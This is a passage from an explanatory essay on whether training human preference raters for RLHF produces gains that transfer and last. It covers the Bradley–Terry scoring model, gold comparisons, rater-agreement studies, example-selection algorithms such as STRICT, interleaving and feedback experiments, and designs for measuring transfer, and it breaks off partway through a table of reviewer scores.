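# Do the gains from training preference raters transfer and last?

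## How raters are taught by example, and what counts as a lasting gain

Preference raters are people who read two or more outputs of an AI system and pick the best one. Developers of language models collect thousands of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output. They then use the scores to train the language model further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

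Before paid work begins, raters usually read instructions, look at worked examples, practise, and take a short test. This training takes time and money, and its value depends on whether, once the examples are gone, raters also judge better on other tasks, on text from other models, and some weeks later. Few researchers have tested this directly with preference raters.

Suppose a company wants good summaries of forum posts. Its raters see a post and two summaries. One is short and accurate. The other is longer and looks more thorough, but it includes a detail that isn't in the post. The company teaches its raters to choose the accurate summary because they might otherwise choose the longer one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a preference for wordy answers as one of the common biases in preference data.

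### From choices to scores

Each item of this kind, a prompt with the outputs to choose between, is a comparison. To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a preference model, meaning an assumed formula that links the value of two options to the chance that a rater picks one of them. The usual choice is the logistic formula, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat assistants should use what they remember about a user, sets out in its standard form. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

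P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability. Training adjusts the reward model until the probabilities it predicts fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

If 60 of 100 untrained raters pick the accurate summary over the padded one, the score difference that best fits this split is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41 in favour of the accurate summary. If 80 of 100 pick it after training, the best-fitting difference is the logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, more than three times as large, though neither text has changed. If only 40 had picked it, the difference would be −0.41, and the reward model would learn to score the padded summary higher. Real projects show each comparison to a handful of people rather than 100, and the reward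 model learns from thousands of comparisons together, but the raters' choices shift its scores in the same direction. The formula treats disagreement among raters as noise and cannot identify a shared preference for long summaries as a mistake.

### An early case: about 100 examples

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early project of this kind at OpenAI, which used a version of the language model GPT-2. The model continued passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and summarised news articles and Reddit posts. Raters chose the best of four outputs, so that each reading of a prompt covered more options. With four options, the chance of picking one is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. With two options, this reduces to the logistic formula above.

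The raters worked for Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers gave Scale only a page of instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. The instructions for the Reddit task did not mention length. They described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that includes information that is not in the post.

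Scale first taught a small group of trusted labellers from the written description. They labelled a large set of outputs, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed those items into the freelancers' real work, tracked how each person did on them, and dropped the ones who did badly. Such items are gold comparisons, which have a known correct answer, either because experts fixed it beforehand or because somebody built the item that way (by planting a false detail in one summary, for instance). Gold comparisons can be used to teach raters, by showing them the answer afterwards, or to test them, without showing it. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends them for teaching mainly where there are strict rules for what counts as right, and warns that a project needs enough of them, with enough variety, to represent the real data.

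Afterwards, Ziegler and colleagues checked how often two people picked the same output out of four. For each task, they took 100 comparisons that five labellers had each answered, and two of the authors answered them too.

| Who was compared | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
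| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers. The table in its appendix, followed here, assigns those two figures to pairs of labellers.)

The authors, who wrote the instructions, agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so a rater who learned one author's judgment perfectly would still disagree with the other on about 40% of ordinary comparisons. A test of training therefore needs gold comparisons with a clear answer, rather than whatever the model produces. On summaries, labellers agreed with each other somewhat more often than with the authors. The margins of error are wide enough that this may be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the labellers had settled on their own standard, and the authors do report that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy.

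We can't tell from these figures what the 100 examples contributed, because nobody measured labellers who had not seen them. The check was also limited, because the 100 comparisons and the gold comparisons that Scale mixed into the work all came from the model before training. As training changed the model's outputs, the gold items became distinguishable from the real ones, and a labeller's record on them was evidence about a kind of text that made up less and less of the job.

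### How recent projects describe their training

Published accounts of rater training have long lacked detail. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an audit of machine-learning papers in social computing, found that 11 of 74 papers mentioned interactive training, with feedback or discussion. The collection of preference data is not documented much better. Lambert calls it one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases.

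The record is uneven across those datasets. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 raters did preliminary assignments and then took an introductory course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which used about 1,000 raters, gives more detail on what happened after the work, when each annotation had at least two human reviews and raters who consistently disagreed with others were removed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, hired through the companies Scale AI and Translated. Specialist work required qualifications such as a relevant degree for science questions or software experience for code.

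The guidelines that Wang and colleagues published closely fit the summary case. They rank correctness above clarity and clarity above length, which should decide only when two responses tie on everything else. In one of their worked examples, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first response, even though it has two errors and the other has one, because the user asked about the winner. The example is useful because it teaches raters not to simply count mistakes.

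NVIDIA's researchers seem not to have known in detail how the vendors taught this material. They noticed that Scale's raters gave firm verdicts while Translated's more often called one response "slightly better", and they suggest that Scale might have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to judge more strongly. They add that easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference. They report high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and credit it to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying judgments, but don't mention teaching as a cause.

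Other projects describe practice with feedback more fully. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, had every rater work through 100 samples with known answers, then gave each an individual report and held group debriefings. Only raters whose agreement with the experts reached the project's threshold went on to live work. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), a dataset on whether responses read as if a native speaker had written them, gave its expert raters live training sessions and a practice test for each of four qualities. Raters who scored below 80% were retrained. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gave 16 raters 20 practice pairs, asked for at least 80% agreement with the authors' answers, and followed up with a debrief. The stated aim was to give raters a shared reading of the criteria without imposing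 one correct taste.

Some projects put more effort into testing raters than teaching them. For *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, candidates had to judge 16 of 20 pairs correctly. The pairs came from a set of 600 that professional artists had judged. In *WBench* (2026), which concerns generated video, 400 crowd workers attended a 30-minute briefing that warned them of common confusions, such as mistaking visual quality for accuracy. Gold comparisons then made up 5% of their tasks, and anyone who scored below 85% on them came up for review. These checks could show whether accuracy lasts, but the description gives only the threshold, not the workers' accuracy over time.

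As described, none of these procedures includes an untrained comparison group, a test on a different kind of judgment, or a retest after a break from the work. The closest thing in recent preference data is asking people the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called it "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts compared paintings, agreement on repeated pairs ranged from 78% to 93% depending on the rater. These figures show how much choices can change on their own within days. But consistency doesn't establish good judgment, since a rater who always picks the longer summary is also perfectly consistent.

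### Gain, transfer and retention

The gain from training is the accuracy of trained raters minus the accuracy of comparable untrained raters on the same gold comparisons. If untrained raters pick the accurate summary 60% of the time and trained raters 80%, the gain is 20 percentage points.

"Comparable" matters because a qualifying test can raise the average without teaching anyone anything. If five candidates are right half the time and five are right 80% of the time, their average is 65%. Rejecting the weaker five raises it to 80%. A fair measure randomly assigns people to training or no training and counts everyone, including those who would have failed the test. Short tests are also imprecise. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, a rater whose true accuracy is 70% passes about one time in four, and a rater whose true accuracy is 80% fails more than one time in three. Passing is therefore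 weak evidence of how large a gain was, and no evidence of how long it will last.

Transfer is a gain on comparisons that differ in kind or source from the teaching set, the examples raters were shown with answers. Retention is the share of the immediate gain that remains at a later test. If a 20-point gain has shrunk to 12 points a month later, retention is 60%. The later test should follow a period without new teaching, because any new teaching would also affect the score.

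A gain can run into three quite different changes, and holding up under one of them is no guarantee for the others.

One test of transfer is a new comparison type, meaning a different task or criterion. Raters who learned to pick accurate summaries might next judge which of two answers to a medical question is more accurate, or which of two replies to a complaint is more polite. A habit of checking each claim against a source should help with the medical answers but do little for the replies. If the raters instead learned to distrust long texts, they could judge the medical answers worse than before, because a medical answer sometimes has to be long to be right.

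Prompts or outputs can also come from a new source while the task and criterion stay the same. The raters still choose the accurate summary, but the summaries now cover news articles instead of posts, or come from a newer model whose made-up details are harder to spot. *MENLO* includes a change of this kind but doesn't measure its effect. Its expert raters qualified on English examples, and the project then collected judgments in 47 language varieties. Whitehouse and colleagues compared their outside raters' work with the experts' answers, but the experts had also qualified on English, so the comparison can't show how much of what raters learned transferred to other languages.

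The remaining change is time. The delayed test is given days or months later and uses the same kind of summaries as the teaching set, from the same model, so any loss is due to the raters.

In commercial work, these changes happen at the same time. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers preference data in weekly batches over about six weeks, with the early weeks used for calibration, and buyers want comparisons of outputs from the current family of models. If raters' accuracy falls from 80% to 70% in week six, the company cannot tell from the drop alone whether they have forgotten their training or the newer model's errors are harder to catch. To find out, it would have to test newly trained raters on the new model's summaries and the week-six raters on the old model's.

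## What a rater learns from the examples: the criterion or a surface feature

In a worked example, a rater sees two summaries and learns which one is better, though not always why. If the accurate summary is also the longer one, the example fits both the rule "pick the accurate summary" and the rule "pick the longer summary." Length is then a surface feature, a visible property that goes with the right answer in the examples but isn't the reason for it. A rater who has learned the length rule can do very well during practice and then choose wrongly when the shorter summary is the more accurate one.

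*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2014) models how a crowd worker learns a rule from examples and presents an algorithm, STRICT, that uses the model to choose the examples. The workers in the study sorted pictures of insects and birds, so any lesson for preference raters is an inference.

### A learner with one rule at a time

In the model, a learner follows one rule at a time. The learner draws the first rule at random from a fixed set, in which some rules are more common than others. The learner answers each example and then sees the correct answer. The learner keeps the rule until a correct answer contradicts it, and then draws again. Rules that have fitted the examples badly so far are less likely to be drawn.

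To put numbers on this, each rule h gives an example x a score h(x). The sign of the score is the rule's answer and its size is the rule's confidence. The correct answer y is either +1 or −1. With two summaries, +1 could stand for "the first is better", and under the length rule h(x) could be the first summary's length minus the second's. After t examples, the probability of drawing rule h is

P_t(h) = (1 / Z_t) × P_0(h) × the product of 1 / (1 + e^(−α·h(x)·y)) over the examples that h got wrong

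P_0(h) is the share of learners who start with the rule, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant α sets how much a contradiction counts. When a rule is wrong, h(x)·y is negative, so each mistake multiplies the rule's weight by less than one half, and by much less if the rule's confidence was high. Earlier theories of teaching assumed that one contradiction permanently eliminates a rule, which corresponds to an infinite α. Singla and colleagues kept α finite, so a learner can return to a rule that an example has contradicted.

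A learner can't tell the correct rule from another rule by seeing examples on which both give the same answers, however many there are.

### Longer or more accurate: a worked case

Suppose that 60% of raters start out with the rule "longer is better" and 40% with "accurate is better". In the first teaching set, the accurate summary is always the longer one. No example contradicts either rule, so the split stays at 60 to 40 however many examples the raters see. Every rater scores 100% on gold comparisons of the same kind, but expected accuracy falls to 40% on comparisons where the longer summary is the inaccurate one. Testing an untrained group on the same gold comparisons would show that the perfect score was not due to training, because that group would also score 100%.

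Now the company adds one comparison in which the accurate summary is shorter. Suppose the length rule's score on this item, multiplied by α, has a size of 2. The penalty factor of 1 / (1 + e²), or about 0.119, cuts the length rule's weight from 0.6 to about 0.072. The accuracy rule keeps its weight of 0.4, so the length rule's share is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.4), or about 15%. Further counterexamples of the same strength shrink that share quickly.

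| Counterexamples shown | Raters with the length rule | Expected accuracy where the longer summary is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 2% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

These percentages come from the formula. Taking the description of the learner literally gives about 9% after one counterexample, because raters who hold the accuracy rule never leave it and only the other 60% draw again. The paper offers a proof that the two calculations always agree, but in this case they don't. Under either calculation, a few counterexamples make the length rule rare.

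A counterexample turns more raters away from the length rule when the rule more strongly favors the wrong summary. If the inaccurate summary is only slightly longer, so that the size is 0.5 instead of 2, 36% of raters still use the length rule after one counterexample. If it is much longer and the size is 4, fewer than 3% do. By this arithmetic, the most useful counterexample pairs a very long, inaccurate summary with a short, accurate one.

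A mistake in the answer key has the opposite effect. If the key marks a longer but less accurate summary as better, it contradicts the accuracy rule. With a size of 2, one such error cancels one good counterexample and restores the split of 60 to 40. Singla and colleagues avoided the problem by removing from their teaching sets every example that the target rule got wrong. A company can do the same only if it knows the right answers, and on ordinary summaries even the people who wrote OpenAI's instructions often disagreed.

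Examples that contradict one surface rule can also strengthen another. Suppose that 40% of raters start with the length rule, 40% with the accuracy rule and 20% with a copying rule, "prefer the summary with more copied sentences", as some of OpenAI's labellers did. The company shows them three counterexamples to the length rule, and in all three the accurate summary also copies more from the post. The length rule almost disappears, but the copying rule's share rises from 20% to 33% because no example contradicted it. To weaken the copying rule, the company needs examples in which the accurate summary copies less.

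A random set of examples may include too few counterexamples, where the shorter summary is the accurate one. If the longer summary is accurate in 95% of the material, a random set of 10 examples has a 60% chance of containing no counterexample, and a set of 20 has a 36% chance. The same imbalance weakens tests of raters. If the longer summary is right in 80% of the gold comparisons, a rater who looks only at length scores 80% on average, which would meet the thresholds of projects such as *MENLO*.

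Some real guidelines do include counterexamples, such as NVIDIA's football question, which contradicts the rule "pick the response with fewer mistakes".

### How STRICT selects examples

STRICT needs three things: a teaching set with known answers, a list of the rules that people might follow, and an estimate of how common each rule is. The goal is the smallest selection of examples that brings a learner's expected error below a target. That problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. STRICT therefore builds its selection one example at a time, and at each step it adds the example that most increases

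F(A) = the sum over all rules h of P_0(h) × err(h) × (1 − the product of h's penalty factors on A)

Here A is the set of examples selected so far, and err(h) is the share of the teaching set that rule h gets wrong. An example therefore counts for a lot if it contradicts a rule that is common and often wrong.

Suppose the longer summary is wrong in 20 of the 100 comparisons in a teaching set, so the length rule has an error of 0.2. The first counterexample adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.881 to F, about 0.106. The second adds about 0.013 and the third about 0.0015. A comparison on which both rules agree adds nothing. If the company will accept an expected error of 1%, STRICT stops after two counterexamples.

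Because the returns diminish in this way, Singla and colleagues could prove an upper limit on how many comparisons the one-at-a-time method needs. In this example, the limit is about 5.5 times the size of the smallest selection that would reach a stricter target of 0.2%.

An algorithm of this kind can correct a wrong rule only if the teaching set already contains items on which that rule fails. If the longer summary is right in all 100 comparisons, for example, the length rule makes no mistakes, so its err(h) is zero and STRICT stops without selecting any examples.

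The paper explicitly assumes that workers who learn to classify the teaching set correctly will also correctly classify new examples from the same distribution, meaning items from the same source in the same mix. The experiments test only this assumption.

### Tests on crowd workers

Singla and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them one of three tasks.

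- In the first, 780 workers learned to tell apart two invented insect species that differed in the size and colour of their heads. Each group had 60 workers, and the groups differed in how many examples they saw and how the researchers had chosen them.
- In the second, 300 workers separated photographs of butterflies from photographs of moths. To find out which rules people follow on such pictures, the researchers first had 60 workers label 160 of them and inferred a rule for each person from the answers.
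- In the third, 520 workers learned to recognise an endangered woodpecker among three woodpecker species.

After the teaching, workers classified new images without feedback, 10 in the first two tasks and 16 in the third. In all three tasks, workers taught with STRICT's examples made fewer errors than untaught workers. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if teaching had no effect, was below 0.001 for the insects and the woodpeckers and 0.01 for the butterflies. Workers also did better the more of STRICT's examples they saw. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't print the figures, so the size of the gain is hard to state exactly. The evidence that STRICT's examples teach better than randomly chosen ones is weaker, with a p-value of 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers.

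The test images came from the same collections as the teaching images and showed the same species, so success on them can be narrow. In the woodpecker task, the researchers' target rule was simple and separated the three species well. It treated a solid breast, a solid belly and a red crown as evidence against the endangered bird. A worker who learned this rule perfectly would mistake any fourth species without those features for the endangered bird. That does no harm when the job is to sort three species, but the things a preference rater judges don't come from a fixed list.

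### Typical examples and varied ones

Unlike real people, the model's learner never forgets an example, considers only the rules on the list, and learns nothing from an example that confirms its current rule. The order of the examples also makes no difference, since the formula multiplies the same factors in any order.

In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) adapted the teaching to each person's answers and made no assumption about the learner's rules. After every answer, their program updated its estimate of which images the person could already classify. It then chose the image that would most reduce expected mistakes on the remaining ones if the person learned it. Participants on Mechanical Turk learned to sort Chinese characters, butterflies, seabed animals or leaves. They saw 9 to 15 teaching images and then classified 30 to 50 new images from the same collection,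 without feedback. Each combination of task and method had 25 to 35 participants, after the researchers excluded people who already knew the subject or answered too fast.

Learners with the adaptive program got 73% of the new images right, compared with 67% for learners who saw random images. Learners who repeatedly saw only the most typical image of each class scored lowest, at 58%. They had appeared to do well during the teaching because they learned to recognise the repeated images. A company that teaches each kind of error with a single textbook case runs the same risk, because its raters may pass the practice round by remembering the cases.

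The program's advantage depended on reacting to the learner's mistakes. When Johns and colleagues used the same method to fix the sequence in advance, assuming the learner would answer everything correctly, the score was 64%, lower than with random images. STRICT also fixes its sequence in advance, but its learner model allows for mistakes.

Learners had a different problem with the leaves. Each class was a genus of several species that don't look alike, but learners tended to assume that a class has one typical appearance and often concentrated on a single species. The adaptive program did no better than random selection on this task. Inaccurate summaries are also a varied class. One may contain an invented detail, another a wrong number, and a third a true statement attributed to the wrong person. A rater whose examples all contained invented details could come to think that inaccuracy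 means only invented details and check for nothing else.

### Explanations

A rater who sees only the correct answer can't tell whether the reason for it was length or accuracy. An explanation can show the rater which it was, even when the teaching set has no counterexample. For example, if the company marks the sentence that has no basis in the post, the rater can see that the problem isn't length.

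*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations for teaching people to classify images. After each answer, some learners saw only the correct label. Others also saw a heat map highlighting the parts of the image that mattered for the label, such as the white spots on a butterfly's wing. The researchers generated these maps automatically from an image-recognition network. Each group had about 40 people, who each saw 20 teaching images and then 20 new images from the same dataset.

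The cleanest comparison is between two groups that saw randomly chosen images, one with heat maps and one without. The maps raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on retinal scans with three possible diagnoses, and from 47% to 59% on three Chinese characters. On five butterfly species, accuracy went from 65% to 67%, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Explanations therefore seem to help in at least some tasks where beginners have trouble finding the relevant part of the picture. It is less obvious how to highlight a fact missing from a summary, because there is no place in the text to mark.

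The team also built an algorithm called EXPLAIN, which combines heat maps with a modified version of STRICT. They modified it because STRICT tended to choose outliers. The worked case above suggests one reason, since the formula gives the most credit to examples on which a wrong rule is confidently wrong, and these are often extreme. EXPLAIN gives preference to images that resemble many others and have clear heat maps. (The terms it adds to the formula are the same for every rule, so they affect the choice of images without describing how an explanation changes a learner's mind.)

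EXPLAIN gave the best result on the retinal scans, at 72%, but only 46% on the Chinese characters, no better than random images without heat maps. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspect the fourth example was the cause. It showed the same character as the third in very different handwriting, most learners got it wrong, and they did worse on that character in the final test. According to the formula, the position of a difficult example shouldn't matter, but learners seem to have drawn a wrong conclusion early and kept it.

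The researchers then replaced the network's measure of which characters look alike with one based on the judgments of 51 workers, and EXPLAIN's score rose to 65%. The original selection had gone wrong largely because the network's measure of similarity did not match the learners'. A company could have the same problem if it picked teaching examples by their difficulty for a reward model, because those examples may not be the ones that confuse raters.

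### Order and contrast

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, studied the order of examples directly. They showed students six landscapes by each of 12 painters, for three seconds each, with the painter's name underneath. For half of the painters, all six pictures came in a row. For the other half, the pictures were interleaved with other painters' work. The students then saw new pictures by the same 12 painters and had to name who painted each one.

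In the first round of answers, 120 students were correct 61% of the time for painters whose pictures had been interleaved and 35% of the time for painters whose pictures had been shown in blocks. Students received feedback after each answer, so later rounds partly reflect new learning. In a second experiment, 72 students saw either only interleaved pictures or only blocks, and scored 59% and 36% respectively. Both orders contained the same number of pictures by each painter, so a model that ignores order can't explain the difference.

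The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought seeing a painter's works together would make it easier to notice what they share. They think interleaving helped because the test required students to tell painters apart, and seeing different painters next to each other draws attention to the differences. Of the 120 students, 78% did better with interleaved pictures, but 78% said that blocks had been at least as good. Asking raters which training they found most helpful is therefore a poor way to choose their training.

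A further experiment tested 80 students on pictures that included some by painters they had not studied, chosen to resemble the work of those they had. The students decided whether each picture was by one of the painters from the study phase. Interleaving raised correct recognition of those painters from 67% to 77%, but students wrongly accepted the lookalikes about equally often with or without interleaving. These tests also came almost immediately after the study phase, so they did not measure retention.

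Later work supports the main result. *Similarity matters* (2019), a meta-analysis of 59 studies, found that interleaving had an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical learner who sees interleaved examples does better than about 66% of learners who see them in blocks. *What you learn is more than what you see*, a 2015 review of how the sequence of examples affects learning, also reports that most studies comparing the two orders favour interleaving.

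Kornell and Bjork describe an exception, a 1956 experiment in which people learned categories of simple drawings better when the examples of each category were shown together. One category was defined by a circle near the top of the picture, a rule that is easy to put into words once a learner has spotted it. Rating criteria are only partly like this. "Prefer the accurate summary" is easy to state, but recognising the many ways a summary can mislead takes experience with cases.

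Showing raters two outputs side by side already provides some of the contrast that interleaving does. A company can still choose whether to group the examples by the reason one output is better or to mix them. If ten examples about invented details come in a row, raters soon know what to look for and stop asking which problem they are facing. In a mixed sequence they have to work that out each time, as they will on the job. The painting results make it reasonable to expect that mixing would help, but judging pairs of texts is different enough from naming painters that the idea needs its own test.

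### Expert solutions and other workers' solutions

The picture experiments tested people on new members of the categories they had learned. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, set a somewhat harder test. Their workers trained on two puzzles that each take several web searches to solve, then were tested on five others of the same type. The test puzzles differed enough from the training puzzles that the researchers expected solving them to involve transfer.

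The researchers assigned workers in rotation to one of five conditions.

| Training | Reached at least one test puzzle | Accuracy per test puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 48% |
| Solve two extra puzzles | 25% | 54% |
| Solve two puzzles, then see an expert's solution to each | 26% | 51% |
| Read an expert's solution to two puzzles | 52% | 61% |
| Check another worker's solution to two puzzles | 44% | 55% |

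Reading expert solutions produced the largest gain, 13 percentage points, and was the cheapest training, at $0.20 per worker. The gain is also the most trustworthy figure in the table, because workers in this group dropped out about as often as untrained workers. In the two groups that had to solve extra puzzles, about three quarters of the workers left before the first test puzzle. If the more capable or more determined workers stayed, those groups' gains of 6 and 3 points are too high.

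The weak result for workers who tried a puzzle and then saw the expert's solution is surprising, because many projects use gold comparisons to teach in this way. Doroudi and colleagues looked at the wrong answers to find out why. Most of the puzzles have several steps, and a common mistake is to give the answer to an early step as the final one. This mistake made up a smaller share of wrong answers in this group than in any other. On a fairly easy puzzle where it was one of the few mistakes people made, the group scored 84%, compared with 67% for untrained workers. On the only puzzle where the mistake wasn't common, the group scored 26%, compared with 43% for untrained workers.

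Doroudi and colleagues suggest that people who have just given an answer look at the expert's solution only to see what they got wrong. They correct that mistake and pay little attention to the rest. The learner in STRICT likewise changes only after a contradiction. Workers who read the solutions without trying the puzzles first had no answer to contradict, and they seem to have learned more. The researchers propose asking workers how the expert's approach differed from their own, so that they study the whole solution, but didn't test this.

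Workers also picked up a surface feature of the examples, their length. The two expert solutions ran to 1,271 and 1,999 characters. Workers who had read them described their own searches in 625 characters on average, compared with 492 for untrained workers, and the researchers think the long examples encouraged the longer descriptions. In a survey, the same workers indicated that they had mainly learned what the requester wanted to see, rating the training 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand the task but only 3.3 for improving their search skills in general.

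A second experiment tested whether other workers' solutions could replace those of experts. In the first experiment, workers who had checked longer solutions tended to do better afterwards (a correlation of 0.46), and whether those solutions had reached the right answer made no clear difference. The researchers therefore had one group check a solution of under 800 characters and then a longer one. This group scored 59%, the same as a new group that read expert solutions, while workers who checked unselected solutions scored 57%. A subset of 34 workers, who happened to check a medium-length solution and then one of at least 1,000 characters, scored 69%. The researchers picked out this subset after the experiment, and it contains only people who completed both checks, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

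If it holds up, length would be useful in one part of the training material and harmful in another. A long account of how somebody reached a verdict gives a rater more steps to examine, and it may be instructive even when the verdict is wrong. But among the outputs that raters compare, the longer one should be the better one only about half the time, so that length gives no clue to the answer.

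## Measuring transfer with held-out gold comparisons

The experiments with pictures and puzzles tested people on new examples of what they had just studied. A company that has taught its raters to pick accurate summaries may also want to know whether they now judge medical answers better. To find out, it needs gold comparisons of a kind the raters did not see in training, and a group of raters without the training to judge the same comparisons.

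### Gold answers and their ceiling

Experts have to settle the right answers before any rater takes the test. At least two of them should judge each comparison separately, since even Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time in their project.

School essays raise the same problem. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment*, an experiment with 295 teachers and student teachers, used grades from experts who had practised on several batches of texts and attended three full days of training. Across scales with four or five points, two experts gave the same grade 52% to 60% of the time. The experiment used only texts on which the two experts agreed. This gives a cleaner answer key but leaves out borderline cases, so scores on these texts probably overstate how well someone does on ordinary work.

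Errors in the key make every gain look smaller. Suppose that a share e of the gold answers is wrong, and that raters find those comparisons no harder than the rest. A rater whose true accuracy is a will then score

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

and any gain shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. With 10% of the key wrong, a true gain of 20 points comes out as 16. With 20% wrong, it comes out as 12. This can distort a measurement of transfer, because experts may be surer of their answers on the taught type than on the new one. If the key is perfect for summaries but 20% wrong for medical answers, raters who apply everything they learned will seem to have carried over only 60% of it.

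### What to hold out

To measure transfer, the company has to keep whole comparison types, prompt sources and pairs of models out of the teaching set, not just single items. Suppose one model wrote all the summaries and often invents dates. A rater who has learned to check the dates will do well on new summaries from that model, but may be no better at catching another model's mistakes.

| Test set | Criterion | Prompts | Models |
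|---|---|---|---|
| Taught type, new items | Accuracy | Forum posts | A and B |
| New criterion | Clarity | Forum posts | A and B |
| New prompts | Accuracy | News articles | A and B |
| New models | Accuracy | Forum posts | C and D |

Each of the last three sets differs from the taught type in one respect, so a smaller gain has one obvious explanation. Medical answers would change both the task and the prompts, which would make the test more demanding but a poor result harder to interpret.

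The longer output should be right in half of each set, but the company should still measure accuracy on each half separately. Training that only taught raters to distrust long texts might raise accuracy from 68% to 80% where the shorter output is right and lower it from 68% to 56% where the longer one is. The average would stay at 68% and hide both changes.

A test after a delay needs fresh items because raters may remember the old ones, but the fresh items may be easier. The usual remedy is to rotate two sets. Half the raters in each group take set X right after training and set Y two weeks later, and the other half take them in the opposite order. If Y is 4 points easier, it raises the average by the same amount at both times.

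Raters should get no feedback during any of these tests, because feedback is further teaching.

### What the control group does

To measure the gain fairly, the company should assign raters at random to a trained group or a control group and count all of them in the results. People who leave before a delayed test are a separate problem. The control group should spend as much time on practice comparisons as the trained group, but without examples, explanations or answers.

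The practice is included because it may improve judgment by itself. The best evidence comes from personnel assessment, where frame-of-reference training teaches managers a shared standard for rating employees through definitions, examples, practice and feedback. *Rater training* (McCusker and Hauenstein, 2017) tested these parts separately against a carefully designed control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Instruction in the standard brought raters closer to each other but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. McCusker and Hauenstein criticise earlier studies for lacking rigorous control groups, which made it too easy to show that training worked.

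Suppose raters score 66% with no preparation, 69% after practice without teaching, and 78% after training. The gain from training is 12 points against a control group that did nothing and 9 points against one that practised. Only 9 points are due to the teaching, because practice alone adds the other 3.

*Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* (2000), a Virginia Tech thesis, used another kind of control group, which received numerical feedback on its accuracy but no training lecture. Some kinds of accuracy seemed to improve anyway. A company could use such a group to find out whether its explanations add anything beyond telling raters the right answer.

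In the experiment with teachers, all participants had the detailed grading guide with its examples, and graded the same ten texts in random order. After each of the first five texts, one group saw a chart comparing its own grades with the experts'. Another group saw a single chart after all five, and a control group only practised, without seeing a chart. On the last five texts, feedback made no systematic difference to accuracy, though it made the teachers more interested in the task.

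The researchers designed the experiment to detect a difference of 0.40 standard deviations but found differences of around 0.15, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also point out that longer training programmes give feedback more than 50 times. The control group had the guide and the examples too, so the experiment tested only what the charts added.

In *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, Attali (2020) got a better result with newly trained raters of test answers. In two experiments, raters received feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored, either as a written explanation of the correct score or as a form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. They became more accurate than raters who received no feedback, and the form worked at least as well as the explanation. The results may differ because Attali's raters learned why a score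 was right, while the teachers saw only how far off they were. But the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Two rounds without a control group

Many projects simply test the same raters before and after training. A recent example is *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether chatbots' replies to people with mental-health problems encourage dependence. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology scored replies from five language models on 20 attributes. They scored each reply on its own instead of choosing between two, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference rating.

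The reviewers scored a first set of items, attended a workshop about their disagreements, and then scored a second set. The three experts who had written the scheme agreed on the gold answers.

| Reviewer | Match with gold, round 1 | Match with gold, round 2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
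| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

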